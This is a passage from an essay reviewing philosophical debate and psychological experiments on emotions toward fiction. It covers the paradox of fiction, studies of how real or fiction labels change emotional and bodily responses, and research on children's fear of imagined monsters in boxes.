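### Emotion as part of planning

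Gendler and Kovakovich (2006), in *Genuine Rational Fictional Emotions*, give the thought theory some of the support it lacked. They draw on the neurologist Antonio Damasio's research on people with damage to the prefrontal cortex, who had emotional deficits and reasoned badly about practical matters. According to Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis, people make good choices partly because they react emotionally to options they are only considering. For example, a driver who thinks of leaving a parking meter unpaid feels anxious about a ticket that does not exist, and so pays. If planning depends on such feelings, then real emotions about unreal situations are a normal part of rational thought, and it would be strange to call them irrational when the situation comes from a novel.

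Langland-Hassan replies that a novel doesn't usually offer its reader a choice. Defenders of the belief requirement can therefore amend it, so that an emotion is reasonable only if the person believes that the situation is real or that it bears on some future decision. Under the amended rule, anxiety about the parking ticket is reasonable, but tears for Anna still are not. Radford had in effect accepted this much already, since he found it reasonable to grieve in advance for a sister with cancer. The brain research does not refute Walton either, because quasi-emotions might be enough for planning.

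Another defense of emotion at fiction is that people cannot keep the useful emotional responses without the others. Neil Van Leeuwen argues that mental images trigger emotion automatically, and that a mind that never responded to fiction would also lack abilities it needs for planning and moral judgment. This is a good excuse for crying at a novel, but it does not justify the crying, because the events in the novel did not happen.

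Whether or not Gendler and Kovakovich's argument answers Radford, it matters for the study of leakage because it implies that less leakage would not always be better. In their view, feeling for a character is a real emotion caused by imagined content, so it is a leak, but it comes from an ability that people need. Someone whose imaginings never affected their feelings would have perfect quarantine and would probably make bad decisions.

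### Langland-Hassan's case against imagination

Gendler, Van Leeuwen and many others assume that a special imaginative state, separate from belief, produces the emotion. Langland-Hassan rejects that assumption here too, just as his single-attitude account explains the pretend tea party with ordinary beliefs and desires. He reports that when he imagines lions attacking a circus crowd, he feels roughly what he feels when he realizes the dishwasher needs emptying.

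Langland-Hassan's main argument relies on people's ability to choose what they imagine. If imagining the lovers' suicides is what makes someone sad at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, then imagining that they live happily ever after should remove the sadness. He finds that it doesn't relieve the pit in his stomach. Viewers who enjoyed a romantic comedy can also imagine during the credits that the couple soon breaks up, and they will leave the cinema as happy as before. If the film itself had three more minutes in which the couple broke up, the viewers' mood would change. He argues that this is because they would then believe that *in the film* the couple breaks up.

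So he drops the disbelief claim, but in a different way from the illusion theorists. Audiences believe that Juliet dies in the play, not that she is actually dead, and they want her to survive in the play. Such a conflict between belief and desire ordinarily makes a person unhappy, and he sees no reason why it should matter that both are about a fiction.

This gives him an answer to Radford. The story of the invented sister stops moving people when they learn that she was made up, because their grief depended on believing the story. Theatergoers already know that Mercutio is fictional, so telling them so doesn't undermine their grief. But feelings about fiction can also depend on a belief that turns out to be false. Suppose that people are watching what they take to be a spoof documentary about an alien invasion, feeling a little anxious and a little amused. If someone burst in and told them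 that it was live news, their mild feelings would immediately become inappropriate, because those feelings depended on the belief that the invasion was fictional.

He adds that audiences can give reasons for their feelings, and that some of these reasons apply only to fiction. Laughing at the killer rabbit in *Monty Python and the Holy Grail* is appropriate because the filmmakers meant it to be funny, though laughing would be monstrous if a real rabbit killed people. A tragedy that ten-year-olds wrote in an afternoon may not deserve tears, even if the events in it are terrible.

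The argument from control is less decisive than it looks, because it compares a brief private fantasy with a whole evening of actors, verse and music. The three extra minutes of film would likewise give viewers new faces and voices to respond to, as well as a new belief. Langland-Hassan doubts that this richness of detail explains much, since elaborate alien-invasion films often fail to move people, but that shows only that richness is not enough to produce emotion. He also has to explain the phobia patients who frighten themselves by picturing a dog. He accepts that imagining can sometimes produce emotion, but thinks the imagining is made up of ordinary beliefs and desires. These patients are not following a story, and they may have no belief about the dog that could explain their fear. Gilmore's objection about pity for Lily Bart also still applies.

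If Langland-Hassan is right, pretense does not leak into feeling when people cry at a play. They have a true belief about the play, which is a real thing, and they are sad because it did not go as they wished, much as football fans are sad when their team loses. Like Walton, he would not count the tears as leakage, but for the opposite reason. Walton treats the feeling as part of the game of make-believe, whereas Langland-Hassan treats it as an ordinary feeling with an ordinary cause.

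### What remains without the belief requirement

Most philosophers who write about fiction now reject the belief requirement, at least as a general rule about emotions. Phobias are the simplest reason. If Frances can fear a dog she believes is harmless, fear doesn't require a belief in danger. Many theorists now say that an emotion requires only an appraisal, a broader kind of evaluation that can start from seeing, remembering or imagining something. Some emotions may be exceptions, since a person can hardly regret insulting a friend, or be ashamed of it, without believing that it happened.

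Friend shows that the usual history of the debate is wrong. In that history, philosophers in the 1970s thought that emotions were partly made of beliefs, Radford and Walton relied on that theory, and both arguments failed when the theory did, which settled the debate. But Radford never held the theory, and he later cited phobias as a counterexample to the belief requirement. In Friend's reading, he relied on the norm that it is correct to respond emotionally to something only if it exists. Since he thought that pity for Anna was the same kind of emotion as pity for a neighbor, he concluded that the same norm applied to both.

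Friend's version of Radford's challenge is harder to dismiss. Suppose someone invents a sister called Sue, tells you about her suffering, and then admits that Sue doesn't exist. If you said you knew this but still pitied her, you would be incoherent. Readers of Toni Morrison's novel *Beloved* know that its heroine, Sethe, doesn't exist, yet they pity her without seeming incoherent. Radford's critics need to explain why pitying Sue is incoherent when pitying Sethe is not.

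A popular answer is that an emotion about fiction only has to fit what is true in the story. Sethe suffers in *Beloved*, so pity for her is correct. Willard goes further, arguing that the norms of engaging with art determine which feelings are rational, and that it hardly matters whether the object of the feeling exists. If Radford's weeping husband had turned his thoughts about infertility into a story, his audience might have wept with him. And if someone laughed all the way through *Schindler's List*, no one would correct them by pointing out which parts were invented.

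Friend thinks that truth still matters. A reader of Anne Rice's vampire novels who hangs garlic around the house for fear of the vampire Lestat is irrational, even though Lestat is dangerous in the novels. A reader who can't recover from grief over a death in *Beloved* is grieving too much, because nobody actually died. Truth can also justify a feeling. *Beloved* is realistic about slavery, so readers who pity Sethe have good reason to pity the real people whose lives inspired the novel. Whether people actually feel less when they take something to be fiction is a separate question, which has to be tested by experiment.

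She therefore prefers to call feelings at fiction *compartmentalized*, and reserves "quarantined" for total isolation. Compartmentalization comes in degrees, and a feeling can be contained in some respects but not others. Nobody tries to rescue Sethe, but pity for her might lead a reader to support reparations for the descendants of slaves. The less accurate a story is in some respect, the more a reader should contain the feelings that depend on that respect. The norm of existence applies in Sue's case because the feeling was about the real world from the start, but it does not apply to pity for Sethe as long as readers keep that pity within the story.

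Friend also thinks it is a mistake to ask whether emotions at fiction are the same kind of emotion as ordinary ones. Emotions involve a bodily response, a feeling, an evaluation and a connection to action, and each of these varies even among everyday cases. Anger at a child who has drawn on the wall differs from anger at a friend's betrayal about as much as either differs from anger at Iago. This position is the most useful one for counting leakage, because it allows the same feeling to count as leakage in one respect but not in another. Pity for Sethe, for example, is inside the story insofar as it is about her, but it leaks insofar as it changes how the reader feels about or acts toward anyone else.

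### If emotions are readiness to act

Philosophers still argue about Radford and Walton, and *Emotions and Fiction*, edited by Sacco, Vidmar Jovanovic and Viola, collects new work on the paradox. One of the editors, Giulio Sacco, has recently argued that the old conclusions are more defensible than most people think. He agrees that the theory that emotions are judgments does not support them. People can sensibly judge that Peter Pan is immature, so if pity were a judgment, they could just as sensibly pity someone who does not exist. He gets a different result from motivational theories, which treat an emotion as an action tendency, a readiness to act in a particular way that takes priority over the person's other goals. In these theories, fear is readiness to avoid a danger, and anger is readiness to retaliate.

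Sacco then argues that feelings for fictional characters are either not emotions or irrational. If they don't include a readiness to act toward the characters, they lack what makes something an emotion, and Walton was right that they are something else. If they do, they prepare people to help or escape from someone they know does not exist. An emotion fits its object only when the readiness is appropriate to that object, so these emotions are irrational, as Radford said. The tennis player's jump is a good comparison because it too prepares the player to do something he knows is impossible.

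Sacco argues that if Charles hides his face behind a pillow, he is trying to end an unpleasant experience, not to escape from the slime. A nervous passenger who takes a pill to calm down is likewise dealing with the fear and not with the danger. Sacco is replying to the possible objection that Charles acts on his fear, and does so sensibly, when he hides.

One response is to deny that emotions always involve readiness to act. A person can admire a mountain or be relieved that a climb is over without being ready to do anything about it. Compassion for the victims of Hiroshima doesn't move anyone to help them, since it is too late, yet no one denies that it is compassion. Werner also argues that forming an intention requires certain beliefs, which people lack when they know that a character is fictional. This is enough to explain why audiences don't try to save the characters, so their inaction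 doesn't show whether the emotion is genuine or has motivating force.

Scarantino accepts that emotions are motivations and argues that feelings at fiction qualify. To be motivated, he says, is to have a goal, to prepare for it in body and mind, and to pursue it if circumstances allow. Charles's racing pulse and tense muscles prepare him to get away. He stays in his seat because he restrains the impulse, just as Aaron restrains his during the flight. Charles has reasons to stay because he knows that the slime is fictional, is enjoying himself, is curious about the ending, and is impressed by the special effects. On this account, emotions motivate people both at fiction and in real life, but people regulate them differently.

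Scarantino's proposal answers Walton better than it answers Radford. If Charles is ready to flee from a slime that he knows does not exist, Radford can say that this is exactly the irrationality he described. This objection can be met by judging the person rather than the impulse, since someone who feels an urge and sensibly overrides it has done nothing irrational. Walton said that Charles feels no inclination to leave, and Scarantino answers that the bodily preparation is itself the inclination. But a racing heart could equally be a sign of excitement, so it cannot show by itself that Charles was restraining an urge to escape.

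The dilemma also assumes that readiness to act is either present or absent. If Friend is right that the connection between emotion and action comes in degrees, a feeling could include a faint readiness that never takes priority over anything, and it would be hard to say which side it supports. The motivational theory also adds a possibility that the older debate lacked. If Scarantino is right, there is more leakage than people's behavior shows, because the story has reached the systems that prepare them to act even when they sit still. The audience's visible behavior would then reflect their self-control as much as their quarantine.

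Philosophers are unlikely to agree soon on whether tears for Anna Karenina are a leak. They agree much more about the garlic, the nightmares and the support for reparations, which Radford, Walton and Friend could all accept as effects outside the story. A count of leaks should therefore keep feelings at fiction separate from effects on action, belief and habit, so that someone who sides with Walton or Langland-Hassan can ignore the feelings without recalculating the rest.

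## How strong emotions at fiction are when measured

Psychologists can test whether people feel less when they think something is fiction, whatever philosophers call the feeling. A good experiment gives everyone the same material but tells some people that it is real and others that it is fiction. If the groups then respond differently, the label must be the cause. Comparing a novel with a news report would not isolate the label's effect, because the two also differ in style, detail and much else.

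Few experiments have met this standard. Humbert-Droz, Garcia and colleagues (2020), in *Lost in Intensity*, a review that also reports two new studies, find three common faults:

- **Both versions are fiction.** Thalia Goldstein (2009) showed people scenes from popular films such as *Love Story*. She told some of them that the director or screenwriter had drawn the plot from personal experience and others that it was invented. The label made no difference to how sad or anxious they felt. But a film based on real events is still a fiction film, and nobody who watches *Lawrence of Arabia* thinks the man on screen is Lawrence.
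- **The material differs.** LaMarre and Landreville (2009) found that people felt guiltier after a documentary about the Rwandan genocide than after a dramatized film about it. The acting, music and editing also differed, so the guilt may have had nothing to do with the label.
- **The instructions change what people think they are looking at.** Oliveira and colleagues (2009) showed people pictures of mutilated bodies, either as real scenes or as the work of film make-up artists. People in the make-up group may simply have seen a real photograph of an unhurt actor. It is not surprising that this upset them less, and it tells us little about how they would respond to an injury in a story.

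*When Fiction Is Just as Real as Fact* (Hartung, Withers and colleagues, 2017) reports a much larger experiment than Goldstein's, in which more than 1,800 people read a short story online. Half were told that the writer always took his inspiration from a real event, and half that he wrote fiction from his imagination. The groups did not differ in how absorbed they were, how much they felt for the main character or how much they liked the story, and the sample was large enough to detect even a modest effect. However, the experiment has the same weakness as Goldstein's, because a story "inspired by" a real event can still be mostly invented, and readers probably know that. The result does suggest that the words "based on a true story" add little to a story's emotional power. People seem to expect otherwise, since Brandeis University's *Emotional reactions to fiction and 'based on a true story'*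 reports that consumers underestimate how much fiction will move them.

### Changing only the label

*The paradox of fiction* (Sperduti, Arcangeli and colleagues, 2016) avoided all three faults. The researchers showed 29 young adults 36 silent video clips of about four and a half seconds each. They told the participants that some clips came from documentaries or amateur videos and others from mockumentaries, fiction films shot to look like documentaries. The word REAL or FICTION appeared before each block of nine clips, and each clip was labelled REAL for some participants and FICTION for others. As the participants watched, the researchers measured their skin conductance, which rises when emotional arousal makes people sweat slightly. The participants then watched the clips again without labels and rated the intensity of their emotion from 0 to 7.

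Negative clips were rated 5.48 on average when labeled real and 5.02 when labeled fiction. Neutral clips were rated about 1.4 under either label. Relative to neutral clips, negative clips labeled fiction therefore raised ratings about 88% as much as the same clips labeled real (a leakage ratio of 0.88). The label had no significant effect on ratings of positive clips or on skin conductance, which averaged 0.44 for negative clips labeled real, 0.42 for negative clips labeled fiction, and about 0.34 for neutral clips.

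The drop in reported emotion is somewhat uncertain, because it narrowly missed statistical significance in a second analysis that allowed for differences between individual clips and participants. However, the fiction label might have lowered emotion more if participants had fully believed it, and many did not. They later rated the clips from 0 (real) to 7 (fictional), and negative clips labeled fiction averaged only 2.15, compared with 1.46 for those labeled real.

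The difference between reported feelings and bodily responses also calls for caution, because the researchers measured sweating during the first viewing, just after the label appeared, but collected the ratings during the second. Participants had had time to think by then, and some may have rated a clip lower because they thought they should feel less about fiction.

Participants also gave higher intensity ratings to clips that brought back personal memories, most clearly for positive clips, and the label did not significantly change this. Goldstein had similarly reported that viewers who had been through an experience like the main character's found the films sadder, whether or not they thought the story was true.

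Humbert-Droz and colleagues suspected that a few silent seconds were too short to draw anyone into a story. In their own studies, they used videos of about five minutes and texts of about a page. The sad ones depicted situations such as people caring for their paralyzed father, while the neutral ones depicted activities such as picking mushrooms. The texts had the advantage that readers could not start noticing the actors.

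Their first study involved 46 women, of whom 27 watched the videos and 19 read the texts. The researchers told them that some items were real and some fictional, without saying which, and asked them to judge. The more fictional a sad item seemed, the less sadness the women reported. The correlation was moderate (−.337), with perceived fictionality accounting for about 11% of the variation in sadness. It doesn't show that seeming fictional made an item less sad, because the women may have judged an item fictional after feeling little sadness at it.

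In the second study, the researchers assigned the labels themselves, which settled that question for reported feelings. People reported less sadness, and less negative emotion in general, when the researchers labeled a sad item as fiction. The label did not affect sadness at neutral items. The researchers found no effect on heart rate or on the activity of the muscle that draws the eyebrows together in a frown. But participants' skin conductance jumped more often during sad videos when the label said fiction.

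Humbert-Droz and colleagues regard fewer skin conductance responses as a sign of more intense sadness, so they interpret this apparently stronger reaction to fiction as a weaker one. They also warn that the result could be a false positive, since they tested three bodily measures and found an effect on only one. If the label had no effect on the body, three independent tests would still produce at least one significant result about 14% of the time. Caution is also warranted because fewer responses under the fiction label could just as easily have been interpreted as weaker emotion. The finding justifies little more than repeating the experiment.

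### Treating an upsetting sight as unreal

Some psychologists study the fiction label as a way of controlling emotion, which they call fictional reappraisal. A viewer who thinks "it's only ketchup" during a bloody scene is using it. Makowski, Sperduti and colleagues (2019), in *Phenomenal, bodily and brain correlates of fictional reappraisal*, showed 33 people negative and neutral photographs, each following the word REAL or SIMULATION. Unlike the earlier experiment with clips, this one found a difference in skin conductance. Negative pictures labeled as simulations produced slightly smaller responses, by 0.09 standard deviations. These pictures also produced a smaller late positive potential, an electrical brain response that increases with emotional arousal.

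Makowski and colleagues think the earlier experiment missed the change in skin conductance because it used fewer stimuli and less powerful methods. This is plausible, since such a small effect would be hard to detect with 29 people and 36 clips. But the two experiments also used different instructions. Makowski and colleagues told participants the simulations could involve actors, stuntmen and make-up, so Humbert-Droz and colleagues think this study has the same fault as the one with mutilated bodies. Participants may have had a weaker bodily response because they thought nobody in the picture was hurt.

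Heart rate showed the opposite pattern. Unpleasant pictures slowed participants' hearts more than neutral ones did, and the slowing was greater when participants believed the pictures were simulations. The researchers suggest that participants were paying closer attention or regulating their emotions. Either could be right, but the result shows that measuring emotion by a single bodily response is risky.

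Participants also reported whether they believed each label, and they believed it about 68% of the time. What they believed predicted their reported arousal better than the label did. Negative pictures that they believed were simulations aroused them less, by 0.25 standard deviations. This comparison has the same problem as the study of 46 women, because a person's emotion can affect what they believe. Here, unpleasant feelings may even have made pictures seem less real, since participants were more likely to reject the REAL label when a picture was unpleasant. The researchers suggest that participants were protecting themselves by deciding that the picture was staged.

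### Newer experiments

There seems to be no meta-analysis of how labelling something as fiction or real affects emotion, and newer experiments have not clarified the effect much. In *Does believing something to be fiction allow a form of moral licencing*, Thompson, Teasdale and colleagues (2023) used a much longer recording, 25 minutes of a real police interview in which a murderer gradually confesses. They told some viewers that it was real and others that actors were improvising from a minimal script. On a scale from 0 to 100 for how upsetting it was, viewers who thought it was real gave an average rating of 43 and those who thought it was fiction gave 50, but the difference was not significant. Disgust and anger at the murderer hardly differed either.

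This experiment also has weaknesses. The researchers excluded 37 people who doubted that they were watching fiction, so the remaining groups were no longer fully random. But the excluded viewers found the interview about as upsetting as everyone else did, so leaving them out probably did not hide a large effect. With only 44 and 42 people in the groups, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. Humbert-Droz and colleagues found that people felt less sadness at five-minute videos when these were labelled as fiction, so labels may still matter once people are absorbed.

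The label did affect how much viewers identified with the murderer. Those who believed he was fictional scored somewhat higher, at 3.36 out of 7 against 2.87. Thompson and colleagues call this a "fictive pass", meaning that fiction lets people identify with someone they would normally keep at a distance. The difference was only just significant and was one of many comparisons, so the study needs repeating. If the result is confirmed, calling something fiction can weaken some responses to it and strengthen others.

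*Buffering effect of fiction on negative emotions* (Iosifyan and Wolfe, 2024) reports four experiments on whether imagining unpleasant pictures as fiction affects later emotions. Some participants imagined that they were witnessing the events in the pictures, and others imagined that the pictures were scenes in a movie. Everyone then saw different unpleasant pictures or videos. The movie group's way of looking at the first pictures carried over to the new material, and they reported less intense negative emotions and less desire to reduce them. Participants who had imagined a bystander witnessing the events also reported weaker negative emotions, though the movie instruction worked better. Part of the benefit may come from taking someone else's point of view.

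### How much the label changes

The best estimate for unpleasant material is that a fiction label lowers reported emotion by around a tenth. The 88% from the experiment with clips is close to the result from Makowski and colleagues, whose negative pictures raised arousal above the neutral level by 1.05 standard deviations when participants thought they were real and by 0.94 when they thought they were simulations, about 90% as much. The agreement is encouraging, but both figures come from small studies of brief images, and one of them depends on what participants chose to believe. There is even less evidence for pleasant material. In a poster for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, researchers report that 101 people found positive clips more pleasant when the clips seemed more real, but this is only a correlation.

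The effect on the body is probably small, and its direction is unclear. Skin conductance fell slightly in one experiment, rose in another and did not detectably change in a third. Skin conductance may also be a poor way to compare real and fictional experiences. *The Paradox of Fiction Revisited* compared people's responses to real social rejections and to improvised fictional ones. People whose hearts, muscles and brains responded strongly to one kind of rejection tended to respond strongly to the other, but there was no such relationship for skin conductance.

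These experiments also involve fairly mild emotions, much weaker than what a reader can feel when a character they have followed for weeks dies. The label might matter more, less or not at all for feelings that strong.

### Mental images and the body

A person's ability to form mental images may affect their physical response to a story more than whether the story is labeled fiction. *The critical role of mental imagery in human emotion* (Wicken, Keogh and Pearson, 2021) compared responses to frightening stories in people with aphantasia, who cannot picture things in their mind, and people without it. According to Scimex's *Imagine your worst nightmare*, 22 people with aphantasia and 24 without it sat alone in a dark room while a story appeared on a screen. Each story began harmlessly and became more threatening. In one, the reader is swimming at a beach, then sees a dark flash in the waves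 and people on the shore pointing. Skin conductance climbed steadily in the people who could visualize the scene but stayed almost flat in those with aphantasia.

The researchers then showed both groups frightening photographs, such as a corpse and a snake baring its fangs. This time the groups' skin responded equally, so people with aphantasia are not simply less emotional.

Neither group believed there was a shark in the room, yet their bodily responses were very different, so belief cannot explain the difference. The result also complicates Lamarque's view that having something vividly in mind is enough to produce an emotion. People with aphantasia presumably understood the stories, but understanding alone did not make them sweat. Having something vividly in mind may produce a bodily response only when it involves a mental image. That might also explain why labeling a video as fiction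 has so little effect on bodily responses, since the label changes what viewers believe but not the images they see.

But thoughts may also affect emotion without mental images. *Propositional Thought Is Sufficient for Imaginal Extinction* is a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed its plan before the data were collected. It found that people with aphantasia could still unlearn a fear by imagining what they were afraid of, as patients with phobias do in imaginal exposure. Imagery strengthened only the fear that people reported, whereas Wicken and colleagues found a large difference in bodily responses. The tasks were different, so both results may be right. Wicken and colleagues also studied only fear, and the people they compared may differ in more than their imagery. It is too early to say that readers with aphantasia are not moved by novels.

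### Why strength does not settle the question

Sperduti and colleagues argued that emotions at fiction are genuine because the body responds to fiction about as strongly as to real events. Jérôme Pelletier, who co-wrote the study, later used the same data to argue for calling them quasi-emotions, as Walton does. The study had 29 participants, so its failure to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none. But Humbert-Droz and colleagues argue that even perfect data on intensity would not settle whether the emotions are genuine.

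Walton's and Currie's theories both allow quasi-emotions to be as strong as ordinary emotions. Walton explicitly denies that intense feelings must be genuine emotions, and Currie accepts that quasi-emotions and genuine ones can feel alike. Equal strength therefore doesn't show that emotions at fiction are genuine, unless one assumes that quasi-emotions would be weaker, which Walton never said.

A weaker response would not prove Walton right either. Ordinary emotions vary widely in strength, and mild irritation is still anger. If a fiction label makes people a tenth less sad, the simplest description may be that they are still sad, but slightly less so.

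Intensity matters more to a different theory of quasi-emotions, from the philosopher Fabian Dorsch. He suggests that a reader of *Anna Karenina* imagines what sadness feels like, much as someone might picture an apple. A pictured apple is usually fainter than one we see, so imagined sadness should be fainter than real sadness. Evidence that emotions at fiction are as intense as ordinary ones would therefore count against his theory. Evidence that they are weaker would not show that he was right, since real sadness can also be weak. His theory also has trouble explaining why people cannot simply decide to feel happy at a sad film, since they can usually choose what to picture.

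Many philosophers doubt that emotions at fiction are weaker than emotions at real events. Oscar Wilde called the death of Lucien de Rubempré, a character in Balzac's novels, one of the greatest tragedies of his life. Alex Neill points out that he may feel more for a fictional character than for real refugees he hears about on the radio. These examples are compatible with the experiments, which change only the label and find a small drop in emotion. A great novel can still move people more than the news does, because a novelist can spend hundreds of pages making readers care about someone, while a news item lasts a minute.

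Humbert-Droz and colleagues think a better test would look at what emotions motivate people to do, since that is how Walton himself separates fear from quasi-fear. It would have to give people a chance to act, since even genuine compassion leads to no action when it comes too late, as with compassion for the victims of Hiroshima. The researchers suggest a virtual-reality game in which some characters are invented, others represent real players, and the participant can help them. Involving real players would raise ethical problems. The result might also be disputed, because if participants helped the invented characters as readily as the real players, Walton could reply that they were only making a move in the game.

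## Children who fear the monsters they imagine

To test whether an imagined thing moves people to act, researchers have to give them a way to act on it. Developmental psychologists do this by having a young child look into a box, agree that it is empty, and then imagine a creature inside. If quarantine were perfect, the child would go on treating the box as empty.

Paul Harris and colleagues ran the best-known experiments of this kind in "Monsters, Ghosts and Witches" (1991). They wanted to know why children who can tell imaginary things from real ones still say that imaginary ones scare them. They first asked four- and six-year-olds whether various things were real and whether other people could see them. The things included ordinary objects, such as a cup, and things the children only imagined, such as another cup or a flying witch. Between 86% and 90% of the answers were right, according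 to Bunce's doctoral thesis reviewing this research, *Children's understanding of distinctions between 'real' and 'not-real'* (2007). Yet half the children said that an imagined creature, such as a witch chasing them, frightened them, according to Galyer's *Emotion Regulation in Dyadic Pretend Play* (2003).

The researchers then placed two black boxes across the room and asked each child to pretend that one held a puppy and the other a monster. The experimenter described the monster with a scary voice and a scary face. Children chose which box to approach first, and whether to put a finger in or poke it with a stick. Most went to the puppy first. Some were wary of both boxes, but those wary of only one were wary of the monster's. They mostly insisted that the monster was pretend, and when they approached its box they preferred the stick.

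An adult who describes a monster in a scary voice may seem to be inviting the child to act scared, so in the last experiment the researchers left each child alone and watched through a camera. Each child first saw that two boxes were empty. Half the children then imagined a monster in one of the boxes, and half imagined a rabbit, leaving the other box empty in their imagination. Children who went to look approached the box with the imagined creature sooner and more often than the other box, and they were as likely to approach a monster as a rabbit. But four children asked the experimenter not to leave because they were afraid, though three of them had said a few minutes earlier that the monster wasn't real. When the experimenter came back, the children's answers showed that they were no longer sure what was in the boxes. Harris and colleagues concluded that children know the difference between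 imaginary and real things, but that imagining a creature tempts them to think it might be there.

The camera mostly recorded interest, though people usually remember this as an experiment about fear. Only four children were frightened, and going straight to a box does not suggest fear of what is in it. An explanation has to cover both the children who wanted the adult to stay and the children who went to look. Psychologists have proposed several. The children may have been confused about what imagining can do, or imagining the creature may have made it seem more likely. They may have felt afraid despite knowing that the creature was imaginary. Or they may have been curious, or playing along with an adult.

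### Were the children confused?

One possibility, which Harris and colleagues called the transmigration hypothesis, is that a child knows the monster is imaginary but isn't sure whether imaginary things can become real. It would then be consistent for the child to say the monster is pretend and still avoid the box, because the monster might have become real in the meantime.

Some three-year-olds do seem to think this way. Woolley and Wellman (1993) asked young children to imagine an object, such as a pencil, in an empty box. About half of the three-year-olds said they would find a real one if they opened the box. Fear can't explain their answers, because a pencil isn't frightening.

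Children may not act on such an answer. Woolley and Phelps (1994) used four boxes: one held a real sock, one was where the child had imagined a sock, one was empty and one stayed shut. When a second adult came in and said she needed a sock, almost all the children handed over the box with the real one. Three-year-olds were still more likely than older children to say that there was really a sock in the box where they had imagined one. So some children said the imagined sock was real but did not act on it, whereas the children in the monster study said the monster was not real but peeked into the box anyway. The difference may lie in the consequences of a mistake. Giving an empty box to someone who needs a sock obviously fails to help her, but peeking into a box that is probably empty does no harm.

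The evidence is against transmigration for children aged four and over. Johnson and Harris (1994) asked children to explain why an imagined thing might be in a box, and few suggested that imagining it had made it real.

A child can also be uncertain about monsters without being uncertain about imagining. In the experiments with boxes, the question was whether *this* box held a monster. Sharon and Woolley (2004), in *Do monsters dream?*, asked 64 preschoolers the more general question by having them sort pictures into trays for real things and pretend things. Earlier researchers had usually offered only those two answers. Sharon and Woolley added a third tray for "not sure", and children used it for 21% of their choices. They sorted the monster like this:

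| Age | Real | Not sure | Pretend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39% | 28% | 33% |
| 4 | 29% | 24% | 47% |
| 5 | 24% | 14% | 62% |

Only the five-year-olds' answers differed reliably from chance, so many of the four-year-olds in the 1991 experiments may not have settled whether monsters exist. If a child thinks there might be monsters somewhere, being careful around a box that an adult has connected with one is not clearly belief-discordant. Children also know that puppies and pencils exist, but they have no need to be careful around them. The monster is therefore a less clean test of quarantine than the other items, though it is the most dramatic.

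The same children were not generally gullible. Between the ages of three and five they became more accurate about clowns, knights, dinosaurs and Superman, but less accurate about the Easter Bunny and Santa Claus, whom 44% of three-year-olds and 71% of five-year-olds put in the tray for real things. Parents and teachers work harder to make children believe in these two than in any of the other characters.

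Sharon and Woolley also asked yes-or-no questions about what each character was like, such as whether it sleeps or eats dinner with its family. Five-year-olds answered these much as adults did, and attributed fewer human characteristics to Santa, the monster and the other fantastical figures than to a real child or the basketball player Michael Jordan. Four-year-olds made the same distinction for physical and social characteristics. So a child may call Santa real and still not think of him as an ordinary person. Sharon and Woolley suggest that young children have an in-between category for such figures, neither definitely real nor definitely pretend.

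In the same study, children who were especially given to fantasy sorted 54% of the pictures correctly, compared with 40% for the others. These children often pretended to be someone else, had an imaginary companion or preferred make-believe games. If frequent pretending wore down the boundary between fantasy and reality, they should have done worse. The study can't show that pretending made them better at sorting, but it gives no support to the worry that children who pretend often will lose track of what is real.

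Bunce points out that the word "real" can mean "existing" or "genuine". A child who asks whether the man in the red suit is the real Santa isn't asking whether Santa exists. When Bunce tested children without using the word, they showed a better understanding that fantasy characters are fictional, so researchers who relied on it have probably underestimated what children know. Woolley, who has studied the question for more than thirty years, still thinks that children can tell fantasy from reality at an early age. She told Life & Letters (2026) that this ability lets them have vivid imaginary companions without confusing them with their real friends.

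### Why look in an empty box?

Johnson and Harris tested children with things that nobody fears. Four- and six-year-olds checked that two boxes were empty and then imagined a fairy or an ice-cream cone in one of them. When the experimenter asked whether the thing was really there, 84% said they were just pretending. The experimenter then left for two minutes, and the children opened the box with the imagined fairy or ice cream sooner and more often than the other one.

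In interviews afterwards, the children fell roughly into two groups. Those Johnson and Harris called credulous were more likely to have opened the box, admitted wondering whether the thing was inside, and appealed to magic to explain how it could have got there. The sceptical children mostly left the boxes alone and insisted the boxes were empty.

Johnson and Harris explained this by availability, the tendency to judge something more likely when it comes to mind easily. Voters who had pictured Jimmy Carter winning, for example, thought his victory more likely. A child who has just imagined ice cream in one box can easily think of it being there, and so takes that possibility a little more seriously than ice cream in the other box. The child then acts on it if a lingering openness to magic is stronger than common sense.

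The second part of this explanation comes from Eugene Subbotsky, who thought that young children have two sets of beliefs, one that they state and another that shows in their behavior. He told four- to six-year-olds a story about a box that turned pictures into objects when someone said the magic words. Most of the children said that this couldn't really happen. He then left each child alone with a similar box, and 90% tried the words. But children don't have to believe in magic to do this. A child who is nearly certain that the words won't work loses nothing by trying them when nobody is looking, and might get something wonderful.

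Bourchier and Davis (2002) rejected a simple split between what children say and what they do. They noted that the children in the 1991 study were inconsistent even in what they said, first calling the creature pretend and later admitting they had wondered whether it was there. The availability hypothesis predicts this change of mind. Woolley (1997) suggests instead that a child who has been poking around in a box may feel obliged to explain this to an adult and use the imagined creature as an excuse. Since the interviews are the main direct evidence that children's beliefs changed, her objection considerably weakens the case for the availability hypothesis.

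Two years earlier, Bourchier and Davis (2000), in *Individual and developmental differences in children's understanding of the fantasy‐reality distinction*, tried to test availability without relying on what children said about themselves. Each child named an animal they would really like to hold, one they would really not like to hold, and one they wouldn't mind holding. The child imagined these animals in boxes in one task and put pictures of them in boxes in another. The children behaved much the same in both tasks. Bourchier and Davis took this as support for availability, because putting a picture in a box involves no pretending but still brings the animal to mind, as imagining it does.

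The inference is reasonable but not conclusive. A box with a picture in it does contain something, and a child may open it to get the picture back. Children can also pretend with pictures as easily as with toys.

Their results on age are harder to dispute. After the researchers had ended the game and left the room, more six- and seven-year-olds than four- and five-year-olds opened the boxes. If opening a box were a sign of confusion or credulity, the older children should have done it less. Bourchier and Davis suggested that the older children opened the boxes because they suspected a trick. They had some reason to suspect one, since an adult who asks a child to imagine an animal in a box and then finds a reason to leave the room is behaving strangely.

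### Were they still playing?

Golomb and Galasso (1995) thought that Harris and colleagues had mistaken play for confusion. In the 1991 study, the experimenter never clearly ended the game, so a child who went to see the rabbit might still have been playing. Golomb and Galasso repeated the experiment, but their experimenter stayed in the room and moved on to a different activity. Very few children went to the boxes.

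In a second study, the researchers made the boxes part of a longer game, a pretend picnic in a pretend forest. During the picnic, 38% of four-year-olds investigated the box with the imagined creature without being asked. After the game ended, only 13% did. This suggests that much of the children's interest in the box was part of the game and ended with it.

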